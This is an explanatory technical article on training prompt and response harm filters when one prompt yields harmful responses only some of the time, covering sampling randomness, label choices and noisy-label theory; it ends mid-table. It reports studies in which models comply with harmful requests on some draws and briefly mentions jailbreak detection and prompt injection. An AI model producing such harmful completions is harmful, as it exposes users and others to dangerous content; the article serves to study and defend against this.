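# Training harm filters when the same prompt sometimes yields harm and sometimes not

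## Why one prompt can give both harmful and harmless responses

A harm filter is a program that keeps a generative AI model from giving users dangerous or abusive material, such as working instructions for a weapon. Most harm filters are classifiers, trained on examples labeled harmful or harmless to predict the labels of new examples. A prompt filter uses only the user's prompt to decide whether to let the model answer. A response filter also reads some or all of the response. The image generator Stable Diffusion ships with a response filter. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an image classifier that runs after generation and withholds inappropriate pictures.

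Labeling a response as harmful or harmless requires a judge, which can be a person or a model. Human judges are slow, so researchers often use a language model instead. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used a version of Mistral 7B that the makers of a safety benchmark had trained on 2,640 prompt-response pairs labeled by humans. The model's agreement with human annotators was 81% on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

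The simplest way to label a prompt is to send it to the model once and have the judge classify the response. This gives a single-draw label, which is 1 if that response was harmful and 0 if not. A second try may give the opposite label even if the prompt, the model and the judge are unchanged, so a prompt filter trained on such labels is trained partly on random variation.

### How a model draws a response

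A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on the subject, lay out the steps. The model reads the prompt and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score *z*. There are usually tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

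p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a number the operator sets. The decoder (the part of the software that picks tokens) draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then scores the whole vocabulary again, with the new token included in its input.

Hydari and Iqbal work through a customer-service agent with four possible next tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their probabilities at three temperatures are:

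| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for details | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The raw scores are the same in every column. A higher temperature only spreads the probability more evenly, so the unlikely options come up more often. Operators can also exclude unlikely tokens by keeping only the *k* most probable ones (top-k sampling) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total (top-p sampling).

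The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a stream of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same stream, so on controlled hardware a rerun with the same seed reproduces the response token for token. Fixing the seed makes a response repeatable, but no more typical of the prompt than any other response. If every prompt is labeled from its response with seed 42, a rerun will give the same labels, but a different seed could change some of them.

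A hypothetical case shows how this affects safety. Suppose a model's reply to a risky prompt depends on its first word. The model refuses after "Sorry", which has probability 0.95 at temperature 1, and gives a harmful answer after "Sure", which has probability 0.05. One response in 20 is then harmful. The share rises to about 19% at temperature 2 and falls to about 0.3% at temperature 0.5 (author's calculations from the softmax formula). Real refusals needn't depend on a single word, but each token becomes part of the context for the next, so two responses that differ early on can end very differently.

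Diffusion image generators vary for a different reason. Schramowski and colleagues explain that generation starts from random noise, which the model removes step by step while the prompt steers the result. The same prompt therefore produces a different image when the starting noise changes.

### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

At temperature 0 the softmax formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time instead, which is known as greedy decoding. This removes the random draw, so in principle one prompt should give one response. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (November 2026) notes that evaluations and automated judges still rely on this, but in practice the same prompt often gives different responses even at temperature 0.

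The responses differ because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digit, and a server may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two greedy runs on the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the answers differed from that word on. Across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit, the standard deviation was zero.

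In a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He traced most of this variation to batching. A server processes many users' requests in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is and can change the order in which numbers are added. According to the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, varying load is the primary reason nearly all services that run language models give inconsistent answers. A user can therefore get a different answer because other users sent more requests at that moment.

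A tiny numerical difference matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several processors, batch sizes and models, and found that the effect on token probabilities was negligible near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding differences should therefore not change a firm refusal, but they may change a borderline one.

Batching seems to change refusals only rarely. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran the same prompts at temperature 0 under different batch conditions on three small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Automatic scoring found a changed safety verdict in 0.51% of cases, but when Kadadekar read 63 candidate cases by hand, only 17 were real changes in behaviour, for a rate of about 0.16%. It is fairly clear that batching caused these changes,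 because 22 of 55 suspect cases flipped again on the standard serving software and none did with routines whose results do not depend on the batch.

### Harm probability

Because the outcome can vary at any setting, it is useful to measure how often it is harmful. The harm probability of a prompt x, written p(x), is the chance that a single response sampled for x is harmful, given a fixed model, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and sampling setting. Changing any of these can change p(x), even if the prompt stays the same. In the "Sorry" and "Sure" example, p(x) is 0.05 at temperature 1 and essentially 0 under greedy decoding. If "Sure" had been the more likely word, with probability 0.6, greedy decoding would have raised p(x) to 1.

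Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, defines nearly the same thing, a failure probability for a fixed model, prompt and temperature, although gibberish also counts as a failure. Broadwater treats each response as an independent toss of a weighted coin but warns that this is an approximation. Repeated responses may share server conditions, which may make error bars that assume independence too narrow.

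### How often the verdict changes

Larsen (2026) measured how often repeated sampling changes the verdict on a harmful request in *The Instability of Safety* (first posted in December 2025, revised in October 2026). The study sent 876 prompts from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku classified every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

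The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one verdict differed from the others.

| Model | All 20 responses | Five seeds at temperature 0 | Five seeds at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

It is lenient to call a prompt unstable when only one of its 20 verdicts differs. If a prompt counts as unstable only when fewer than 16 of the 20 verdicts agree, the share of unstable prompts falls to between 6.7% and 12.0%, depending on the model.

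The figures in the temperature-0 column are far above Kadadekar's 0.16%, but the two studies differ in models, prompts and scoring, so they are not directly comparable. The judge certainly caused some of Larsen's flips, because it sometimes gave different verdicts on identical texts. The responses also varied a good deal. Llama 3.1 gave the same response, byte for byte, in all five greedy runs for 73.4% of prompts, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%.

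Higher temperature makes verdicts less stable, but it is less clear whether it also makes a model more harmful on average. In Larsen's data, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0 (3.0%), perhaps because the responses were less coherent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, found the opposite trend, with failures rising from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at 1.0. Fraser and colleagues found that Llama-based models produced more harm at the higher temperature, but they saw no discernible effect in Mistral-based models. I would measure the effect in a new model rather than assume its direction.

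The instability also varies widely by topic. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests failed the 16-of-20 test, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. One request for copyrighted content got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. Larsen attributes this to the models' uncertainty about whether reproducing such content counts as harm. Copyright requests make up about an eighth of the prompts, so the flip rate should be lower than the overall rate for a filter that does not cover copyright.

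For a prompt filter there is some encouragement here, because the wording of a prompt carries information about its stability. A simple statistical model with eight surface features, such as word count and the number of sensitive terms, predicted which prompts would be unstable with an AUC of 0.73. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random unstable prompt above a random stable one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

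Larsen also measured how often smaller samples matched the majority verdict of all 20 responses. One response matched it for 92.5% of prompts, three for 95.1%, five for 96.3% and ten for 97.8%. These figures are for Llama 3.1 8B only, with a different judge (Llama 3.1 70B) and all temperatures mixed together. They are also somewhat inflated because the smaller samples come from the same 20 responses, so a sample of ten is half of the set it is compared with. At a fixed temperature, a single response matched the majority of five seeds for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

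But a majority verdict is a lenient target for a harm filter. Few operators would be happy with a prompt that gives a harmful response 4 times in 20, yet its majority verdict is harmless, so a single harmless sampled response counts as a correct result.

The study has other limits. All four models are small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently. The prompts are direct requests, without the disguises people use to get around a model's training. The three-way verdict also raises the flip rate, because a move from refusal to partial answer counts as a change. When Larsen counted partial answers as full compliance, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Counting them as refusals lowered it to 11.4%. These two lower rates are the better guide for a filter with yes-or-no labels. Twenty responses are also too few to reveal rare harm. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language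 Model Output Distributions* (2026), the share of queries with at least one harmful output from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.6% with a single greedy response to 74.0% with 10,000 sampled responses.

### Earlier benchmarks with many generations

Earlier work also scored prompts over many generations. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentence openings from the web, had language models continue each one 25 times, and reported the chance that at least one continuation was toxic. For GPT-3, that chance was 0.87 when the opening was toxic and still 0.50 when it was not.

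The I2P benchmark, which Schramowski and colleagues released with their preprint *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), does something similar for images. It has 4,703 prompts from real users, each with an estimate of the share of its images that are inappropriate. The three examples in the paper's opening figure have shares of 20%, 60% and 80%. The study generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion, and automatic classifiers flagged 39% of all the images as inappropriate, though these classifiers lean towards false alarms. Only 1.5% of the prompts were toxic as text, so a list of banned words would have caught very little.

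Researchers still use I2P in this way, and recent results show that many prompts give both safe and unsafe images. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, generated ten images per prompt with each of two newer models. With FLUX.1 Dev, 54% of prompts gave at least one unsafe image, but only 25% of all images were unsafe. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the figures were 78% and 46%. Each model's two percentages would be equal if every prompt gave either ten unsafe images or none.

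Many text benchmarks nonetheless score each prompt only once. Fraser and colleagues ran one such benchmark of 440 prompts five times on the same model at temperature 0.7. The scores varied enough that a researcher could draw different conclusions depending on the run.

### A running example

Nobody knows the exact harm probability, p, of a real prompt, so this example uses an invented set to show how single-draw labels behave. The set has 10,000 prompts in three groups, with one response drawn for each prompt. The last column shows the average number of harmful responses, the number of prompts times p (author's calculation).

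| Group | Prompts | Harm probability p | Harmful responses, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 9,000 | 0.001 | 9 |
| Middle-risk | 800 | 0.05 | 40 |
| High-risk | 200 | 0.6 | 120 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 169 |

With a perfect judge, a filter builder would thus get about 169 prompts with the label 1. The total is fairly steady, falling between 150 and 188 in about 95% of repetitions (author's calculation, assuming independent draws).

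The set of prompts that get the label varies much more. If the builder draws a second response for every prompt, about 169 responses are again harmful, but only about 74 prompts give harm both times, 72 of them high-risk and 2 middle-risk (author's calculation). Of the 40 middle-risk prompts labeled 1 in the first round, 38 would be labeled 0 in the second. In each round, about 80 of the 200 high-risk prompts go into the training data as harmless, even though high-risk prompts give harm more often than not.

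## Deciding what the label should mean

In the running example, all 10,000 single-draw labels correctly record what happened on one try. If the builder instead wants the labels to identify prompts that usually lead to harm, about 129 are wrong: 80 high-risk prompts are labeled 0 and 49 other prompts are labeled 1 (author's calculation).

A builder can choose among at least five meanings for the label. In the table, a change of model includes a new version, system prompt or temperature.

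| Label | Question it answers | Who would want it | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent | Does the prompt ask for something harmful? | A team that runs one filter for several models or looks for abusive users | The label stays the same |
| Single-draw label | Was this response harmful? | The builder of a response filter, or someone investigating an incident | The builder needs a new response |
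| Majority verdict over k responses | Does the model usually respond harmfully? | A researcher describing typical behaviour | The builder needs k new responses |
| Harmful at least once in k | Can a user get a harmful response within k tries? | A tester looking for weaknesses | The builder needs k new responses |
| Harm probability, p(x) | How often does the model respond harmfully? | An operator who wants to limit the number of harmful responses | The builder needs a new estimate |

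### The case for intent labels

An intent label depends only on the text of the prompt. A request for working malware is harmful whichever model receives it, so a builder can put one filter in front of several models and keep it after updating one of them. Labels based on responses go out of date. A prompt that yields harm with probability 0.001 today may yield it with probability 0.6 after an update, and a filter trained on the old responses would let it through.

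Intent labels also cover failed attempts. If a model refuses a user's request for malware, the user can resend it, reword it or try another model. An operator who wants to warn or ban that user needs to know about the first attempt. Making these labels also doesn't require anyone to generate or read harmful responses.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to keep its responses safe, whereas earlier models learned to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. Under the new policy, the model should still refuse a user who states a clear intent to cause harm, even if the policy would otherwise allow the information.

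Their main objection is that the text of a request often does not reveal the user's intent. They gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two versions of a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model fully answered the neutrally worded version and refused the more suspiciously worded one, although both asked for the same information. Many requests are dual-use, meaning they could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, the request "exploit this buffer overflow" could come from a security student or an attacker. They call intent "relatively subjective".

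*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu et al., 2026) tests how models handle intent using 115 sets of prompts. Each set contains benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Models often gave a safe response to one paraphrase and an unsafe response to another. The paraphrases share an intent label, so the label cannot account for the difference. Chance may account for some of it, because the benchmark scores only one response per prompt.

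Intent labels also miss harm that nobody asked for, such as the toxic text that GPT-3 produced from harmless sentence openings.

### How builders label intent

One way to label intent is to choose it before writing the prompt. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) used language models to generate harmful requests in 13 categories, along with harmless requests that look dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process?" They disguised some prompts of both kinds with two to seven tactics that real users use to get around safety training. They checked the labels with GPT-4, which matched the majority of human annotators in a 500-item audit on 92% of items for prompt harmfulness and 82% for response harmfulness.

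For their test set, Rao and colleagues had three people label each prompt and response and judge whether the model had refused. They kept the majority label and removed items on which no two people agreed, which could happen because annotators had an "unsure" option. Agreement on prompts was 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. *Granite Guardian* (2024) also collected separate labels for prompts and responses, with three annotators for each of 7,000 pairs.

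Separate labels for the prompt and the response help because people confuse the two. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that annotators disagreed about safe responses to unsafe prompts, even though their task was to judge only the response.

*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) had at least three annotators give a single verdict on each whole conversation and used the majority verdict as the prompt's label. If the verdict was unsafe, three language models judged the response separately, so that a refusal could still count as safe. Prompt labels had no such correction, so an ordinary question that happened to draw a harmful response could be labeled unsafe, which would in effect make this a single-draw label. This is a real possibility because Mistral 7B, which wrote most of the responses, complied with many harmful requests.

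*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) re-annotated 1,275 difficult prompts from the WildGuard data. Six students read only the prompt, wrote one sentence on what the user wanted and rated the harm on a four-point scale. The guidelines were to describe the user's underlying goal, leave out any framing that disguised it and assume nothing about the user's motives beyond the text. One prompt about a sharpshooter in a dystopian future was actually a request for tips on aiming in a video game, and was labelled "completely safe".

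After Ferrao and colleagues reduced the scale to safe or harmful, Cohen's kappa between annotators was 0.55. The new labels differed from the originals for 27.5% of prompts, with 15.2% moving from safe to harmful and 12.3% the other way. The rate of changed labels for the whole dataset is probably much lower, because the study selected prompts that a group of classifiers had scored between 0.35 and 0.65 for harm. Still, an intent label may depend on who assigns it, even if it doesn't depend on which model receives the prompt.

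Some builders give these borderline prompts a category of their own. Ghosh and colleagues offered annotators the option "Needs Caution". *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a language model that labels the intent, then the type of risk, and then chooses between safe, unsafe and borderline. The filter in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a "controversial" class, which counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. Neither mode scored best on every benchmark, which suggests that the benchmarks use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe.

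Other builders discard borderline prompts. The strictest rule keeps only prompts on which all annotators agree. *BabelSafe* (2026) is almost as strict. It uses five language models as annotators and keeps a prompt only if at least four agree. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the training data then lacks the ambiguous prompts that the filter will have to classify in use. A test set made this way will also overstate the filter's accuracy.

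Annotators can agree about a prompt even when the model's responses to it vary. Five people can all call a request harmful while the model gives a harmful response only once in 20 tries. Requiring agreement may even remove many of the prompts with the most variable responses. In an exploratory analysis, Larsen found that responses were slightly more stable for prompts with obvious danger words such as "hack" or "bomb", which are presumably also the easiest for annotators to label.

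Labels can also preserve disagreement among annotators. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a filter for Polish text, learns from soft labels, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that give the share of annotators who put a text in a category. A soft label of 0.3 means that 30% of annotators saw harm in the text, whereas a harm probability of 0.3 means that 30% of the model's responses to a prompt are harmful. The two numbers look the same in a training file, so a builder who combines datasets should check which one each file contains.

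### How often prompts labeled malicious lead to harm

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, compared prompt labels with models' responses. They took 6,000 prompts from four public collections, kept the original labels, and sent every prompt once to each of seven open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent and gave a clear verdict on 41,944 prompt-response pairs.

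The prompt label and the response label agreed on only 50.46% of pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06, barely above chance. The main reason is that 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful. At those rates, agreement could not have exceeded about 50.7%, even if every harmful response had followed a malicious prompt (author's calculation).

Roughly 97% of the harmful responses followed prompts labeled malicious (author's calculation from the published totals). The malicious label therefore misses very little harm in this corpus, which supports the case for intent labels. Its weakness is false alarms, since at least 93% of the responses to malicious prompts were safe. However, misses are rare partly by definition, because a response can hardly comply with malicious intent if the prompt has none.

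Two people checked the judge on 1,050 pairs, 150 from each model. They agreed with each other on 92.6% of pairs, and with the judge on 95.4% and 92.6%. Prompt labels matched the judge on 62.8% of the same pairs and the two people on 61.1% and 57.4%, so the judge's errors do not explain why it disagrees with the prompt labels. One person was stricter, marking 161 responses as harmful while the other marked 103. The judge marked 163, or 15.5% of the sample, about four times the rate in the full corpus, so the sample must have contained extra harmful pairs. That may be why the judge agreed with the prompt labels on more than 50.46% of the sample.

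Harm also varied by model. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one model, 159 from exactly one and only 18 from all seven. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a prompt label cannot show which model will fail.

That conclusion is reasonable, but these counts are weak evidence for it. Each model answered each prompt only once, so chance alone can make unanimous failure rare. If all seven responses had come from the same model in the running example, about 504 of the 10,000 prompts would give at least one harmful response, and only about 6 would give seven (author's calculation).

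There is better evidence of real differences between the models. All three Gemma models failed on 43 prompts that no other model failed on. If the prompts with exactly three failures (at most 332) were spread evenly across the 35 possible groups of three from the seven models, each group would have fewer than ten (author's calculation). The overall rate of harmful responses ranged from 1.5% for one Qwen model to 6.2% for the largest Gemma model. To measure how much of the variation is due to the model and how much to chance, researchers would need several responses from each model to each prompt.

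A more serious limitation is that the prompt labels don't all mean the same thing. In AdvBench, one of the four collections, "malicious" means a harmful instruction. In two others it means prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a model disregard its operator's instructions, whether or not the result would hurt anyone. Those two collections supplied 2,658 of the 3,178 malicious prompts, or 84% (author's calculation). The 50.46% figure therefore mostly compares injection attempts with harmful responses. Agreement could be quite different for a label that records requests for dangerous content.

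### Labels based on one or more responses

A label based on one sampled response is right for a response filter, because the filter classifies the same text that the label describes. For a prompt filter, that label describes only one of the responses the model might give, so builders often sample several responses and combine their labels.

A majority verdict shows what the model usually does. As k grows, it comes closer to a test of whether p is above 0.5. In the running example with k = 5, it marks about 137 high-risk prompts, about one middle-risk prompt and practically no low-risk ones. With k = 25, it marks about 169 high-risk prompts and almost no others (author's calculations). Sampling more responses will not help identify the middle-risk prompts, even though they account for almost a quarter of the harmful responses.

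The majority label can also depend on how partial answers are counted. In Larsen's study, one request for harmful instructions got 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. The majority label is harmful, by 17 to 3, if partial answers count as harmful, and harmless, by 12 to 8, if they do not.

The label "harmful at least once in k" is much more sensitive. One response is harmless with probability 1 − p, so k independent responses are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is harmful is therefore

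1 − (1 − p)^k

The table shows how many prompts in the running example would get this label on average (author's calculations).

| Responses per prompt, k | Low-risk (of 9,000) | Middle-risk (of 800) | High-risk (of 200) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 40 | 120 | 169 |
| 5 | 45 | 181 | 198 | 424 |
| 25 | 222 | 578 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 857 | 795 | 200 | 1,852 |

The prompts and the model are the same in every row. The choice of k sets a hidden threshold, because a prompt has an even chance of getting the label when p = 1 − 0.5^(1/k). This threshold is about 0.13 for k = 5, 0.027 for k = 25 and 0.007 for k = 100.

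The label is also a blurry threshold. Suppose an operator wants to block every prompt with a harm probability above a harm limit, τ, of 0.02. In the running example, 1,000 prompts exceed this limit, comprising all the middle-risk and high-risk ones. At k = 25 the label happens to mark the right number of prompts, but 222 of them are low-risk, and it misses 222 middle-risk prompts.

Gehman and colleagues used k = 25 for toxic text. *Aya Model* (2024) adopted their measure and notes that it rises with k, so a reported figure means little without the value of k.

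Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, defend the label as a measure of capability, meaning what a model can produce if someone keeps asking. The argument is good when k has a real-world meaning, such as the number of retries a service allows. They also found that most of the increase came within about three responses, and they suggest that a moderate number is often enough, but they tested only up to five. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the number of harmful prompts kept rising up to 10,000 responses, and the ranking of models changed. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful responses to fewer prompts than Qwen 2.5 7B at first, but not after 1,000 responses per prompt.

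A large k also magnifies the judge's mistakes, because a single false alarm is enough to mark a prompt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test with 50 harmful requests and 100 responses to each. A keyword check, which counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success for the user, marked every request. Two other automatic methods marked 80% and 50% of the requests, and manual inspection marked about 42%. Some of the responses the keyword check counted as successes were incoherent text with a few words from the request.

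The choice of label can decide whether a safety measure seems to work. Xue and colleagues tested SAeUron, a method that edits an image model's internal features, with ten images per prompt. On FLUX.1 Dev, it lowered the share of unsafe images from 24.7% to 21.0% but raised the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image from 54.0% to 57.3%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the share of unsafe images fell from 45.7% to 39.6%, while the share of prompts with at least one rose from 77.8% to 84.1%. SAeUron seems to have spread fewer unsafe images over more prompts, which is an improvement for an operator who counts harmful images but not for a tester who counts vulnerable prompts.

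### Harm probability as the label

The harm probability p(x) does not depend on k, and it determines how likely a prompt is to get any of the other response-based labels, for any k. Summing p over all incoming prompts gives the expected number of harmful responses.

The main drawback is that a builder has to estimate p from a limited number of responses, and the estimate holds only for one model and its settings. Luo and Gowda's results suggest that reusing labels from another model can be risky. One of their simple detectors, trained on responses from a small Qwen model, had an AUC of 0.95 on a larger Qwen model's responses but only 0.52 on Gemma's, which is close to guessing. Their detectors classify responses, so a prompt filter may transfer better or worse.

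A yes-or-no verdict also gives mild and severe harm the same weight. In GPT-5's training, Yuan and colleagues scored the safety of each response between 0 and 1, with lower scores for more serious violations. A filter builder can keep yes-or-no verdicts and still account for severity by estimating a separate p for the worst kinds of harm and giving it a lower harm limit.

Builders can change their choice of label later if they store enough information. They can convert a record of "3 harmful responses out of 25", with the model version and settings, into a majority label, an at-least-once label or a soft label of 0.12. If they store only "harmful at least once", they can't recover the count. An intent label belongs in a separate column because response counts can't replace it. For example, a request for malware that the model always refuses has a harm probability near zero, but the operator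 may still want to know who sent it.

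## What noisy-label theory says about labels from one response

In the running example, an operator with a harm limit of 0.02 wants all 1,000 prompts above the limit labeled 1 and the rest labeled 0. By that standard, about 849 of the 10,000 single-draw labels are wrong. The label is 0 on 760 middle-risk and 80 high-risk prompts that the filter should block, and 1 on 9 low-risk prompts that it should allow (author's calculation).

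Label noise is a difference between the recorded label and the one the builder wanted. Theorists have studied it since the 1980s and have shown that a builder can often train on noisy labels as if they were correct and still get the best possible classifier. With a harm limit of 0.02, however, this approach gives a filter that allows every middle-risk prompt. The theory explains why and suggests a remedy that works with single-draw labels.

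### Four models of label noise

A noise model describes how recorded labels come to differ from wanted ones. Its main parameter is the flip rate, ρ, the probability that the recorded label is wrong. Some models have one flip rate, ρ₁, for inputs whose wanted label is 1 and another, ρ₀, for inputs whose wanted label is 0.

Suppose the wanted label of an input x is 1 with probability w(x). The recorded label can be 1 because the wanted label was 1 and stayed that way, or because the wanted label was 0 and the noise flipped it. The probability of a recorded 1, written o(x), is therefore

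o(x) = (1 − ρ₁)·w(x) + ρ₀·(1 − w(x))

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves this for flip rates that vary from one input to another, which includes the simpler models as special cases.

| Noise model | The flip rate depends on | Probability of a recorded 1, o(x) | Usual condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Nothing | ρ + (1 − 2ρ)·w(x) | ρ < 1/2 |
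| Class-dependent | The wanted label | ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)·w(x) | ρ₁ + ρ₀ < 1 |
| Instance-dependent | The input | ρ(x) + (1 − 2ρ(x))·w(x) | ρ(x) < 1/2 for every x |
| Instance- and label-dependent | Both | ρ₀(x) + (1 − ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x))·w(x) | ρ₁(x) + ρ₀(x) < 1 for every x |

Under the conditions in the last column, the recorded label carries some information about the wanted label. At a constant flip rate of 1/2, for example, the recorded label would be a coin toss whatever the wanted label was.

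Label noise is easiest to deal with when every label has the same probability ρ of being flipped. Diochnos (2026) shows in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that a classifier with a true error rate of R then disagrees with the recorded labels at a rate of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)·R. As long as ρ is below 1/2, a more accurate classifier always disagrees less with the noisy labels, so a builder can pick the best one without seeing a clean label. Doing so takes more data, because noise narrows the gap between classifiers. At ρ = 0.4, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10% disagree with the recorded labels 41% and 42% of the time, a gap of one point instead of five. The number of examples required by Diochnos's theorem grows with 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 25 at this flip rate (author's calculations).

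Class-dependent noise describes annotators who miss harm more often than they label harmless responses as harmful. One of the two flip rates can exceed 1/2, as long as their sum is less than 1. Instance-dependent noise describes cases where some inputs are harder to label than others, such as blurry X-rays or ambiguous prompts.

### Correcting for known class-dependent rates

If a builder knows ρ₁ and ρ₀, the training procedure can compensate for them. A classifier learns by minimizing a loss, which is a penalty for predictions that are far from the label. Let ℓ₁ be the penalty that a prediction gets if the label is 1, and ℓ₀ the penalty if the label is 0. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace them with corrected penalties:

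recorded 1: ((1 − ρ₀)·ℓ₁ − ρ₁·ℓ₀) / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)

recorded 0: ((1 − ρ₁)·ℓ₀ − ρ₀·ℓ₁) / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)

Suppose annotators miss 20% of harmful examples and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. The penalty is 1.27ℓ₁ − 0.27ℓ₀ for a recorded 1 and 1.07ℓ₀ − 0.07ℓ₁ for a recorded 0. A harmful example is recorded as 1 in 80% of cases and as 0 in the other 20%, so its average penalty is ℓ₁ (author's calculation). On average, the classifier gets the same penalties as it would with clean labels. On one synthetic dataset, this approach reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the training labels corrupted.

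*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to neural networks and to more than two classes. Its "backward" correction is the method above in matrix form. Its "forward" correction adjusts the model's prediction and leaves the loss function unchanged. If the model gives an example a 0.6 probability of harm, the annotators in the example above should record a 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.5, so the loss compares 0.5 with the recorded label. The forward correction did better in the paper's experiments.

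Natarajan and colleagues also found that class-dependent noise does nothing worse to the best classifier than move its threshold. An input's wanted label is more likely 1 than 0 exactly when o(x) is above

(1 − ρ₁ + ρ₀) / 2

which is 0.425 for the annotators above. A builder can train on the recorded labels as they are and then cut at 0.425, or get the same effect by giving missed harm and false alarms different weights during training. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels*, extend this work to other measures of performance, again for class-dependent noise.

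In practice the builder has to estimate the flip rates, and Patrini and colleagues found that this was the bottleneck. Their method looks for "perfect examples", whose wanted label is certain. If the wanted label of such an example is 1 but the recorded label is 1 only 80% of the time, then ρ₁ is 0.2. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) similarly searches for a group of inputs on which the recorded label is as consistent as possible, and its estimates have guaranteed accuracy.

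### Whether a single-draw label is noisy

If the filter is meant to predict the harm probability, p(x), a label from one response contains no noise. The label is 1 with probability p(x), so it is a fair draw from the target, although one draw gives little information about p(x). Menon and colleagues also allow labels to be uncertain in clean data, and use "noise" only for uncertainty that the labeling process adds, such as through a judge's mistakes. Diochnos lists "probabilistic concepts", where the target is itself a probability, separately from models in which noise flips a correct label.

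Now suppose the filter is meant to answer a yes-or-no question: is p(x) above the harm limit, τ? Every prompt then has one correct label, and the single draw can contradict it. For a prompt above the limit, the label is wrong whenever the response happens to be harmless, so the flip rate is 1 − p(x). For a prompt below the limit, it is p(x). With τ = 0.02, the running example looks like this (author's calculation):

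| Group | Prompts | Harm probability p | Wanted label | Flip rate | Wrong labels, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
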